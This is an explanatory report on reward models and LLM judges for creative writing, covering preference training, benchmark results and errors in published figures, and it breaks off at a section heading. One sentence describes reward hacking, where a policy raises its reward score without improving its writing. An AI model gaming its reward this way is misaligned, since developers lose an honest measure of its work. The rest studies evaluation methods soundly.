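# Reward models for creative writing and other tasks without correct answers

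## What is a reward model, and what changes when a task has no correct answer?

A reward model is a program that scores a piece of text. It is usually a language model with a small change at the output. Developers train it to predict which of two texts people would prefer. They then use its scores in place of human judgments, because people cannot read every draft a language model produces during training.

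Some tasks don't need a reward model because a computer can run code against test cases or compare a final number with the answer key. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes simple rule-based checks as enough for these tasks and uses a learned judge for tasks that are hard to verify. Hard-to-verify tasks make up a large share of what people ask for. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a study that trains models on short fiction and health questions, cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves open-ended generation, which includes creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanation. Stories are an extreme case. *StoryAlign* (2026), which evaluates and trains reward models for fiction, describes writing as inherently subjective and without standardised solutions.

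In *Lecture 8* of his course on training models from human feedback, Nathan Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer. As an example, he asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One answered in neat rhymed couplets, the other in looser lines with a castle and some fish flakes. Neither poem contains a mistake that would settle which is better, but most readers will have an opinion, even if they couldn't write a good goldfish poem themselves.

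### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI described a widely copied method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. Other collectors show only two responses and ask how much better one is, sometimes allowing a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a story that a reader liked slightly more is recorded the same way as one that the reader liked far more.

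To build the reward model, OpenAI took a language model, removed the final layer that predicts the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number. What connects that number to the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring text A to text B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

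$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives one story 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1/(1 + e^−0.8) comes to 0.69, so the model predicts that a reader will prefer the first story with a probability of 69%. Training then compares this prediction with what a reader chose, through the loss

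$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reader did choose the first story, the loss is 0.37, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the reader chose the other one, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores towards each other more than twice as hard. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they predict the labels best. Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, and scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%.

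The formula's assumption that all texts fit on one scale, whatever their virtues, matters a good deal for writing. If three readers rank three stories from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce that cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model fits it best by scoring all three stories equally and predicting 50% for every pair. Lambert lists such cycles among the ways real preferences break the theory behind a single score, along with the need to fit tone, length, honesty and taste into one number.

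The formula also treats disagreement as noise around that scale. A prediction of 69% could describe a crowd in which every reader picks the first story about seven times in ten, or one in which 69% of readers always pick it and 31% never do. The best-fitting scores are the same in both cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that people make preference judgements under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, on a mix of prompts that covered much more than creative writing.

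*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that much of this disagreement is not random. The researchers examined the individual votes behind two collections of chat preferences. Annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, often assigning more than one per pair. Aesthetic taste played a part in 14% and 22% of the sampled pairs, and verbosity in 38% and 44%. Reward models favoured one response almost as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. One widely used model gave its favoured response an average probability of 84% where annotators agreed and 76% where most of them had called a tie. The prompts came from general chat, so the shares for fiction alone could be quite different, and taste would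 probably matter more there.

### Picking a draft and training a writer

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n. A language model writes *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with 16 responses per prompt. Best-of-n does not change the language model, so the result can never be better than the best of the *n* responses.

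Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In OpenAI's version the policy earns

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π the policy under training and π₀ the model from which it started. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its size. OpenAI added it because a policy that optimises too hard against an imperfect score can raise the score without improving the writing, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

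In either use, the reward model has to compare texts that one language model, or closely related models, wrote for the same prompt. If the language model is strong, nearly all of these texts will be competent, so a reward model that can tell a good story from a broken one but not from a dull one is of little help.

### Scalar models, generative models and LLM judges

A scalar reward model, the type described so far, takes one text at a time and outputs one number. *GRAM* (2025) describes the main alternative, a generative reward model, which takes the prompt and both responses together and outputs a verdict in words, in the simplest case the letter A or B. Training raises the probability of the letter that matches the human label. Many generative reward models write a critique before the verdict. Because such a model compares the two texts directly, its verdicts don't have to fit a single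 scale, and it could in principle reproduce the circle of three stories above.

An LLM judge looks much the same from outside, but it is a general language model prompted to compare two texts. It has no training for the task, so any taste it has comes from its general training. *RightDiff* (2026), which compares methods from all three families, describes LLM judges as having broad knowledge of the world but being prone to stylistic shortcuts.

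Developers have been moving away from scalar reward models. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced them with a generative reward model that judges outputs against rubrics, or written lists of criteria. The same network serves as both policy and judge, and DeepSeek trains the two abilities together. The company reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. Whether a weakness of scalar models on fiction carries over to the newest systems depends partly on where the rubrics come from.

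### What the benchmarks measure

Reward models are usually measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred text the higher score, by any margin. Random guessing scores 50% on average, but its score varies more on small test sets. On 1,200 pairs, it would score between about 47% and 53% nineteen times out of twenty. On 30 pairs, a typical number for a single narrow genre, the range is 32% to 68%.

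Some benchmarks use sets of four texts instead, with one correct choice, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. Scores from the two formats can't be compared directly. A scorer that picks the better text in 80% of pairs would pick the best of four only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), assuming its three comparisons were independent.

RewardBench 2 uses the four-way format for most of its 1,865 prompts, and it is a fair example of how developers test general reward models, the ones trained mainly on chat, safety, code and mathematics. Malik and colleagues built it from six domains:

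| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often subtle |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint that code can check |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is wrong |
| Safety | 450 | Most often, they comply with a request that the model should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | They drift off the question |
| Ties | 102 | They fall outside a set of equally valid answers |

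In one item, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and the rejected answers call it obtuse. In another, on the rules of cricket, a rejected answer includes an invented "bat-smacking bonus". The Ties domain comes closest to allowing for several good answers, but it still has wrong ones. For example, when the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, a model does well if it scores every real colour above every wrong answer without strongly favouring one real colour. The Focus domain includes requests for writing, and the best overall model in the paper gets 98.4% there. This shows that the model can spot a response to a different question, but not that it can tell which of two on-topic stories is better.

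Malik and colleagues avoided labels based on human or machine preference because such labels turn somebody's subjective taste into a target. The first *RewardBench* likewise built pairs in which one answer was better for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or an incorrect fact in the other. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. But the tasks in that check were mostly mathematics, code, factual recall and instruction following, so the correlation supports using the benchmark for checkable work and provides hardly any evidence about fiction.

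A reward model can learn to penalise errors like the slip about the triangle. Every reader can find the slip in the text, and annotators consistently mark down slips like it, so training can tie a recognisable pattern to a low score. Choices between two competent stories show no such clear pattern. One story may be spare and the other lush, and annotators may favour the spare one in this pair and the lush one in the next. Perhaps a subtler pattern explains both choices, or perhaps they were made by two people with different tastes.

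Accuracy is lower wherever the label records a preference instead of a fact, even outside creative writing. LMArena's 2024 paper *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* used 16,038 votes from 6,120 people comparing pairs of chatbot answers. On the harder prompts, the best scorer, a group of LLM judges, matched 68.6% of the votes. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably looks only at length, matched 59.8%, so its margin over chance was about half as large. Much of a scorer's accuracy on human preferences can therefore come from a feature that has nothing to do with quality.

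ByteDance Seed and the research group M-A-P tried to remove such features. For *Beyond Correctness* (2025), they collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, excluding responses with serious errors of grammar or fact and pairs with large differences in length. Scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs, barely above the 50% expected from chance. The paper concludes that current training from human preferences mainly teaches models to detect objective errors.

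### Three explanations for a low score

That conclusion is plausible, but a score near 50% does not establish it. The reward model may never have learned literary taste because its training pairs contained few stories and plenty of signals that were easier to learn. If so, more and better preference pairs about writing should raise its accuracy, and the gain should extend to new stories and readers.

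The model may instead have learned the taste of a different group of readers. Contractors who rank chatbot answers for clarity and polish have preferences about prose, and a model that learned them could rank writing consistently but differently from novelists or the regulars of a fiction forum. Its accuracy would then depend on whose preferences it was tested against, and for some groups it could fall well below the 50% expected from guessing.

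A third possible explanation is that readers themselves disagree. If the people who supply the labels split 60 to 40 on a typical pair, even a model that always predicted the majority choice would match only 60% of individual votes, and more training data would not raise that limit. Merging several votes into one label hides the disagreement but doesn't remove it. All three explanations can be true at once, in proportions that vary by genre. Telling them apart requires knowing who supplied the labels and how often they agreed, as well as the model's accuracy.

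## How often do general reward models pick the writing that people prefer?

General reward models pick the preferred piece of writing in roughly half to two-thirds of pairs on most published tests. They reach about 75% on mixed collections of chat preferences, and the best get above 80% on tests built around subtle errors. Individual models' scores on writing vary far more, from well below chance to above 80%, and some of the most quoted figures seem doubtful when checked against the tables they come from.

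### A test without the obvious errors

WritingPreferenceBench, introduced in *Beyond Correctness*, has the lowest averages of the benchmarks. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Two creative-writing instructors drafted short outlines for 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fairy tales to product reviews and letters of apology. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each outline into a full prompt, which the instructors revised until both were satisfied, usually after three to five rounds. One prompt asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard, with an old shopping list still on its door. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to every prompt, so none of the responses were written by people.

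An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. After eight hours of training, eleven annotators from a professional annotation service, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative work fit for publication, a 2 competent but predictable work, and a 1 formulaic work. Two responses became a preference pair if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one, their scores differed by at least one point, and no other large difference, such as length, could explain the choice.

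The pairs that passed have a clear winner. In English the preferred texts average 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, and in Chinese 2.6 and 1.1. A typical English pair therefore contains one text that the annotators thought publishable and one they found predictable. Choosing pairs this way also removes many on which readers would have split, so disagreement explains less of a reward model's low score here than it would on raw votes. The labels also reflect the guidelines, which required annotators to mark down rigid templates, such as a subheading at the start of every paragraph. Readers without those instructions might have chosen differently.

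The pairs are only loosely matched for correctness and length, though the paper describes them as matched on both. The median rejected text in Chinese scored 1, which the guidelines assign to responses with problems such as the wrong language or awkward word choice. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, because a minority of very long texts raises the preferred average (the standard deviation is 1,802 words for preferred texts and 593 for rejected ones). In Chinese the medians differ by about 10%. A scorer that always chose the longer text would probably beat 50% on the English pairs, but the averages alone aren't enough to calculate by how much.

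### What lies behind the averages

*Beyond Correctness* tested seven reward models and 14 LLM judges. The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, the judges averaged 53.9%, and the best of the three generative reward models, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8%. The paper concludes that scalar models and LLM judges do no better than random guessing, and that generative models can do better because they write out their reasoning before the verdict, but its tables support only weaker versions of both claims.

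The scalar average combines eight scores, one per model and language. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, where guessing would rarely reach 53%, so it has learned something about which texts these annotators prefer. It also scored 55.6% in Chinese. The other three models scored between 46.8% and 53.5%. One of them, Nvidia's AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to do well on poems.

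The results also seem to contain a copying error. In English, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same average (46.8%) and standard deviation, and their scores match to the decimal place in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two models with different sizes and training would almost never match this closely over 1,200 pairs, so at least one row is probably wrong. Dropping one of them raises the scalar average only to 53.5%. The error matters more for the paper's claim that larger scalar models do no better, because Skywork-Gemma-2-27B is the only large one it tested.

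The LLM judges' scores varied even more widely, from 42.0% for OpenAI's o3 in Chinese to 68.7% for ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro in English. In English, nine of the 14 judges beat guessing by more than sampling error would explain, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.7% and Claude 4 Opus at 61.0%. But in Chinese, four judges scored below 46%, the bottom of the range expected from guessing on 600 pairs.

A score of 42%, well below chance, means that a judge consistently leaned towards the texts that the annotators rejected, unless the test was flawed. It may have been, because LLM judges can favour whichever text comes first, or second, regardless of content, and the paper's description of its judging protocol does not mention showing each pair in both orders.

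### One model's 81.8%

The 81.8% figure is one model's score in one language. That model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative reward models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The six generative scores average 64.6%, 12 points above the scalar average. The paper's introduction gives a lead of 29 points because it compares only the best score with the scalar average. Without RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the generative average is 58.1%, about five points above the scalar average.

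The 81.8% score may also be wrong. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 59.8% for the same model on WritingPreferenceBench in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their scores by genre are fractions that fit the number of English pairs in each genre, so a switch of language does not explain the 22-point difference. For a sibling model, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, the two papers give similar scores, 57.4% and 56.8%. However, Xu and colleagues were presenting a rival reward model, and its 63.2% would have looked poor next to 81.8%.

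But *Beyond Correctness* contains conflicting figures too. Its discussion gives 62.5% as the accuracy of the top bilingual reward model. Its results section gives 64.5% as the best generative score in Chinese, but the table has 73.3%. The table also lists 85.9% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on English scripts. The other scores in that column imply 23 pairs, and no whole number of correct answers out of 23 gives 85.9%. That score could be a typing error, but the two figures in the text are harder to explain that way.

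The order of the texts could explain part of the gap. When Xu and colleagues reversed the order within every pair in one instruction-following test, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 82% to 70%. Until someone reruns the model on WritingPreferenceBench in both orders, a true accuracy nearer 60% seems at least as likely as 81.8%.

### Do the scores swing between genres?

*Beyond Correctness* calls the variation in accuracy across genres its most concerning finding. The abstract gives a range from 18.2% to 81.8%, and the paper infers that the models have memorised brittle rules for each genre instead of learning a general idea of good writing. For scalar models, both ends of that range come from a very small number of Chinese poems.

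The evidence is in the fractions. Of the 21 scores for Chinese poetry, 20 are multiples of 1/11, so the models presumably judged 11 pairs, although the paper promises at least 20 per category in each language. A score of 18.2% is two right out of 11, and 81.8% is nine. The standard error of a score on *n* pairs, for a model whose true accuracy is *p*, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{11}} \approx 0.15$$

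or 15 percentage points for a model that guesses. Such a model gets two or fewer right, or nine or more, about once in 15 attempts. With 21 models, one or two results that extreme would turn up even if every one of them were guessing.

The paper's main example is AceMath-7B, which scores 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. The role-playing scores are consistent with a sample of only 13 pairs, and the difference between two samples that small has a standard error of about 20 points. The 43-point gap is therefore just over two standard errors. It is also the widest of the 28 possible gaps between eight genres, so it is much less remarkable than it looks.

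The same trick recovers the size of every Chinese genre in the reward-model table: 184 pairs of fiction, 120 of functional documents, 109 of humour, 105 of promotional writing, 47 of non-fiction, 13 of role-playing and 11 each of poetry and scripts. These add up to exactly 600. Now suppose a scalar model were equally good, at around 50%, in all eight genres. Sampling error alone would still scatter its genre scores, with a standard deviation of roughly

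$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{0.25}{n_i}} \approx 0.10$$

where $n_i$ is the number of pairs in genre *i*. That is 10 percentage points. The paper reports standard deviations between 8.2 and 11.3 points for the four scalar models in Chinese, so sampling error could account for nearly all of the swing.

In English, by contrast, the smallest genres have 23 to 29 pairs, and sampling error should scatter the scores by about 7 points, but the reported standard deviations run from 7.3 to 12.4. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B share a row of scores that includes 33.9% for English fiction. The scores for that genre are consistent with about 345 pairs, which would put 33.9% about six standard errors below 50%. Whichever model earned that score chose the rejected story about twice as often as the preferred one, yet it scored 59.6% on non-fiction.

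English scripts show a similar pattern among the LLM judges. Thirteen of the 14 scored below 50%, and three got only four of 23 pairs right. A guesser would do that badly less than once in 700 attempts. All the judges saw the same few scripts, so the 13 low scores are much weaker evidence than 13 separate experiments would be. The judges probably share some preference about scripts that is the opposite of the annotators'. Genres therefore do differ in English, but the headline range of 18.2% to 81.8% is poor evidence of this.

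### Picking one story out of four

StoryRMB, the benchmark from *StoryAlign*, covers only fiction. Each of its 1,133 items has a premise, one preferred story and three rejected ones. A reward model gets an item right only if it gives the preferred story the highest score, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

The researchers developed 624 premises with the help of language models, around themes such as existentialism and ethical dilemmas. They added 600 from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas and the stories people wrote from them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and Qwen-Long each wrote a story for every premise, and some items also include the story written by a person.

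Language models did much of the labelling. GLM-4.5, Qwen2.5-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 scored the stories for creativity, coherence, fluency, characterisation and relevance, as well as overall, and the overall scores gave each of these models a ranking. The researchers compared the rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. For *m* stories it is

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{m(m-1)/2}$$

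where $N_c$ is the number of pairs of stories that two rankings place in the same order and $N_d$ the number they place in opposite orders. Four stories make six pairs, so two identical rankings have a tau of 1, and two that disagree about a single pair have (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the average tau among the four models fell below 0.6, human annotators ranked the stories themselves. Otherwise a majority vote of the models produced the ranking, and people then checked it. A person who checks a proposed ranking may well accept one that they would not have come up with alone.

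The seven general reward models in the test, all scalar, averaged 28.5%. ArmoRM did best with 49.7%. Two Skywork models and GRM scored between 31.0% and 32.7%. InternLM2-20B-Reward (21.3%), InternLM2-7B-Reward (18.7%) and QRM (14.9%) scored below the 22.5% to 27.5% expected from guessing on this many items.

The order of the texts can't explain the low scores of these three models, because a scalar model reads one story at a time. An inability to judge the stories, or disagreement among readers, wouldn't push a score so far below chance either. The models must be rewarding something that is more common in the stories labelled as worse. Part of the explanation may be that existing reward models tend to favour machine-written stories over the human ones in the set. A low score on StoryRMB therefore sometimes reflects a definite preference that differs from the labels.

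LLM judges did much better. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, the highest of any existing model, followed by Grok-3 at 62.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.8%. Even Qwen3-8B, a small general model, reached 53.5%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 24.3%, about the same as guessing. The judges chose among four stories, so guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% on pairs, which makes 66.3% a stronger result than it would be on pairs.

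On WritingPreferenceBench, where people supplied the scores, LLM judges averaged only about a point more than scalar reward models. Their lead was much larger on StoryRMB, probably partly because of how the stories were labelled. The votes of four language models decided most of the rankings, and an LLM judge may have similar preferences to those models, in which case part of its accuracy reflects agreement between models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok also wrote many of the stories in the test, and they may have favoured their own style.

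*StoryAlign* sorts its items by the criterion on which the preferred story was furthest ahead. Only three of the seven general reward models did best on the items decided by fluency, although the paper reports that reward models generally do. InternLM2-20B-Reward, one of the other four, got 41.2% of the relevance items right and 17.3% of the fluency items.

### The same models on chat and on stories

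*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public reward models on five general benchmarks and two writing benchmarks. Using the same models on both kinds of benchmark helps separate differences between benchmarks from differences between models. One writing benchmark, LitBench, has 2,480 comparisons between Reddit stories, labeled using readers' votes. The other, WQ-Arena, has 1,959 pairs of writing from LMArena, the site where visitors vote on chatbot answers.

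RM-R1-14B scored 81.1% on RM-Bench, a test in which answers on chat, code, mathematics and safety differ subtly in content. It scored 65.1% on LitBench and 58.9% on WQ-Arena. *Beyond Correctness*, which lists the model under a longer name, reports 62.5% in English and 62.6% in Chinese. These four sets of writing preferences were labelled by Reddit readers, chatbot users and two groups of trained annotators. Because the model scored 16 to 22 points lower on all four than on RM-Bench, the drop is hard to attribute to a quirk of one benchmark.

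The other strong general models had even larger drops in accuracy. UniRRM-14B scored 82.7% on RM-Bench but 63.1% on LitBench and 56.8% on WQ-Arena. CE-RM-4B, a smaller model, scored 79.5% on RM-Bench but 57.4% and 52.8% on the two writing tests, the lowest of the six models on both. The six models averaged 71.9% on RM-Bench, 63.4% on LitBench and 56.9% on WQ-Arena.

| Benchmark | Size | Chance | General reward models | LLM judges |
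|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | 1,200 pairs | 50% | 46.8–62.6% (scalar), 56.8–81.8% (generative, top score in doubt) | 46.4–68.7% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese | 600 pairs | 50% | 51.2–55.6% (scalar), 50.3–73.3% (generative) | 42.0–62.7% |
| StoryRMB | 1,133 sets of four | 25% | 14.9–49.7% | 24.3–66.3% |
| LitBench | 2,480 pairs | 50% | 57.4–69.8% | 62.8–67.0% |
| WQ-Arena | 1,959 pairs | 50% | 52.8–59.2% | 55.5–59.6% |
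| HelpSteer3 (chat, code, science) | 1,287 pairs | 50% | 73.4–79.1% | 71.3–72.1% |
| RM-Bench (chat, code, mathematics, safety) | 1,327 prompts | 50% | 57.2–82.7% | 65.8–69.9% |

*The last four rows come from Li and colleagues, whose two LLM judges are Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.*

The six models also scored between 73% and 79% on HelpSteer3, where the labels are human preferences and there is no answer key. So preference labels don't by themselves explain accuracy near 60%. Many HelpSteer3 prompts are about code or science, where an error can decide the preference. But accuracy is also low on some tasks other than writing. On HREF, which measures agreement with human annotators on ordinary instructions, the six models scored between 58% and 65%, about the same as on LitBench.

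Models that did well on the general tests did not necessarily do well on stories. UltraRM-13B came last of the six on RM-Bench, with 57.2%, but first on LitBench, with 69.8%. LitBench's labels come from Reddit, so if UltraRM was trained on Reddit votes, that could explain some of its lead. Li and colleagues do not report what UltraRM's training data contained. They list the public models only for reference, because the models' training data and underlying language models differ. On WQ-Arena, where training on Reddit votes would presumably help less, UltraRM scored 59.1%, level with RM-R1-14B.

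Li and colleagues also used two general language models as judges without training them. One, Gemma3-12B, scored 67.0% on LitBench and 59.6% on WQ-Arena. It beat every reward model except UltraRM on the first test and roughly matched the best on the second. On RM-Bench it scored only 65.8%, far behind RM-R1-14B and UniRRM-14B. Those two models' training in judging answers gave them no visible advantage on stories over Gemma3-12B, which had none. A stronger judge may do better. *UniCreative* (2026), which develops a judge for creative writing, reports 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, apparently on LitBench.

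*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports a contrary result for one scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored near chance on WritingPreferenceBench but 66.5% on a private writing test. The paper describes that evaluation as unfinished and draws no conclusions from it. Another reward model scored 29.7% on the same test, and the overall average reported for that model does not match its three scores, so the 66.5% result deserves little weight.

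### Newer judges and the order of the texts

More recent language models also often fail to pick the writing that people prefer. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, in English and Chinese. They showed each pair twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results. Qwen3-32B did best with 63.9%. GLM-5.1 scored 59.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4%, Kimi-K2.6 55.9% and GPT-5.2 52.7%. With so few pairs, guessing can produce a score about six points above or below 50%, so GPT-5.2's score is consistent with guessing. A written rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but barely changed most of the others.

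Longer texts were not harder for the judges, and some judges did better on the longest pairs. The preferred text in those pairs may often have been much longer, and the judges may have tended to prefer longer texts, but Chen and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The order of the texts had a large effect. When the two texts in a pair swapped places, GPT-5.2 changed its choice of text in 46% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62%, and Kimi-K2.6 in only 11%. A judge that changes its choice is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on that pair, which pulls its average accuracy towards chance.

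The judges differ more once those pairs are excluded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same verdict in both orders on 100 pairs and, based on its published scores, appears to have agreed with the annotators on 72 of them. Kimi-K2.6 was consistent on 235 pairs and agreed on 133, or 57%. GPT-5.2 was consistent on 142 and agreed on 78, or 55%. The pairs on which a judge is consistent are probably easier, so 72% overstates how well DeepSeek-V4-Flash could do on the full set. Still, its modest total comes largely from sensitivity to order, which developers can reduce by asking about each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts. Kimi-K2.6 rarely contradicts itself, so the same method would leave most of its disagreement with the annotators.

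## Where do reward models part from expert writers?

Language models used as judges disagree most sharply with expert writers when comparing a person's text with a machine's. In the clearest case, GPT-4o chose a machine's paragraph over an established author's more than nine times in ten. General reward models are harder to predict, and one chose the author's paragraph almost as often as GPT-4o chose the machine's. In some tests, ordinary readers also prefer machine prose, but only slightly.

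### The Writing Quality benchmark

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) merged five collections of writing preferences into the Writing Quality benchmark, which has 4,729 judgements. Each judgement includes a writing instruction, two responses and a label for the better one. They count four of the collections as expert-labelled and one as crowd-labelled. The crowd-labelled collection is the set of LMArena votes that Li and colleagues used under the name WQ-Arena.

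| Collection | Judgements | Texts | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | A paragraph of *New Yorker* fiction against a machine's version | The benchmark assumes the author's is better |
| LAMP-test | 1,206 | A machine's paragraph, the same paragraph edited by a language model, and one edited by a person | Three professional writers ranked them |
| Style Mimic | 300 | A paragraph by an award-winning author against a writing student's imitation | The benchmark assumes the author's is better |
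| Art or Artifice | 144 | A *New Yorker* story and three machine versions | Three experts ranked them |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two chatbot answers to a request for creative writing | Visitors to the site voted |

The four expert collections count every pair twice, once in each order, so their 2,770 judgements come from 1,385 pairs. Expert readers ranked the two texts in only 675 of those pairs, just under half.

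Published authors probably write the better paragraph most of the time, but not every time. A good reader could prefer either paragraph in one Style Mimic pair, where Cheryl Strayed and a student each describe a mother's last hours in hospital, with green Jell-O by the bed and very blue eyes.

The benchmark counts these pairs in both orders, so a bias toward the first or second text can't explain a score far below 50%.

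| Model | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP-test | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5% | 68.8% | 40.3% | 67.3% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 54.9% | 39.2% | 47.3% | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 67.4% | 39.8% | 68.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 85.4% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
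| General reward model (Skywork-8B) | 90.3% | 68.1% | 54.2% | 34.0% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 100.0% | 72.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% |

Few of the leading models tested by Chakrabarty and colleagues are guessing, even though their averages are near 50% and the paper concludes that they barely beat guessing. OpenAI's o1 averages 51.7% because it usually chose machine-written text over work by *New Yorker* authors, which lowered its score, and usually chose award-winning authors' work over students', which raised it. The average also gives each collection equal weight, so 72 pairs from Art or Artifice count for as much as 1,959 from LM Arena.

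Results from the Skywork model, which scores 93% on RewardBench, suggest that automatic scorers don't simply favor machine prose. It picked the *New Yorker* author 90.3% of the time, but it preferred the student's imitation to the award-winning original in about two-thirds of the Style Mimic pairs. Guessing would rarely pick the original in less than 42% of 150 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain that preference, though the scores don't show what does.

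High scores on Synthetic Mirror don't require literary judgement, either. Pangram is software for spotting AI-written text. It doesn't assess quality, yet it got every Synthetic Mirror judgement right and beat all the LLM judges on the overall average. Any scorer that can recognise human writing and rates it higher will do well on Synthetic Mirror.

LAMP-test is a better check on taste, because professional writers ranked the texts and all three versions of a paragraph tell the same story. The LLM judges scored between 37.8% and 41.4%. Random guessing on its 603 pairs would score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time, so the judges tended to prefer the version that the professionals ranked lower. Skywork scored 54.2%, at the upper edge of the range for guessing.

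The professionals cut phrases like one in a LAMP passage about a narrator sitting in a car in heavy rain, waiting for a phone call. The machine's draft describes the rain as "drumming out a rhythm" to match the narrator's heartbeat. The editor removed that line and several others, and the passage's quality score rose from 3.3 to 7.0 out of 10.

Five worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 7.5% to 39.5% on Synthetic Mirror and from 47.7% to 67.3% on Style Mimic. The model could evidently already distinguish many of these texts, but needed examples of which kind to favour. On LAMP-test, where the texts differ in individual phrases, the examples raised its score by less than three points.

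### The restaurant in Tours

The paper illustrates the problem with a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. She describes a dinner in a brightly lit restaurant in Tours with mirrors along the walls, and the resentment of customers whom the staff looked down on for not eating à la carte. In the machine-written version, the narrator adjusts her glasses, notices the waitress's averted eyes and realises that this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me".

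The LLM judge chose the machine's version. It rated that passage as tighter, more focused, smoother and emotionally deeper, and Ernaux's descriptions as too literal. The machine's narrator explains what the dinner meant, which Ernaux leaves the reader to work out, and the judge counted this explanation as depth.

This fits other comparisons of human and machine fiction. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of the habits of AI fiction, cites earlier research in which human stories had more emotional ambiguity, cultural nuance and unexpected twists than stories by GPT models. A judge that rewards clarity and flow won't necessarily reward these qualities, and may well penalise ambiguity.

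### Human stories in StoryRMB

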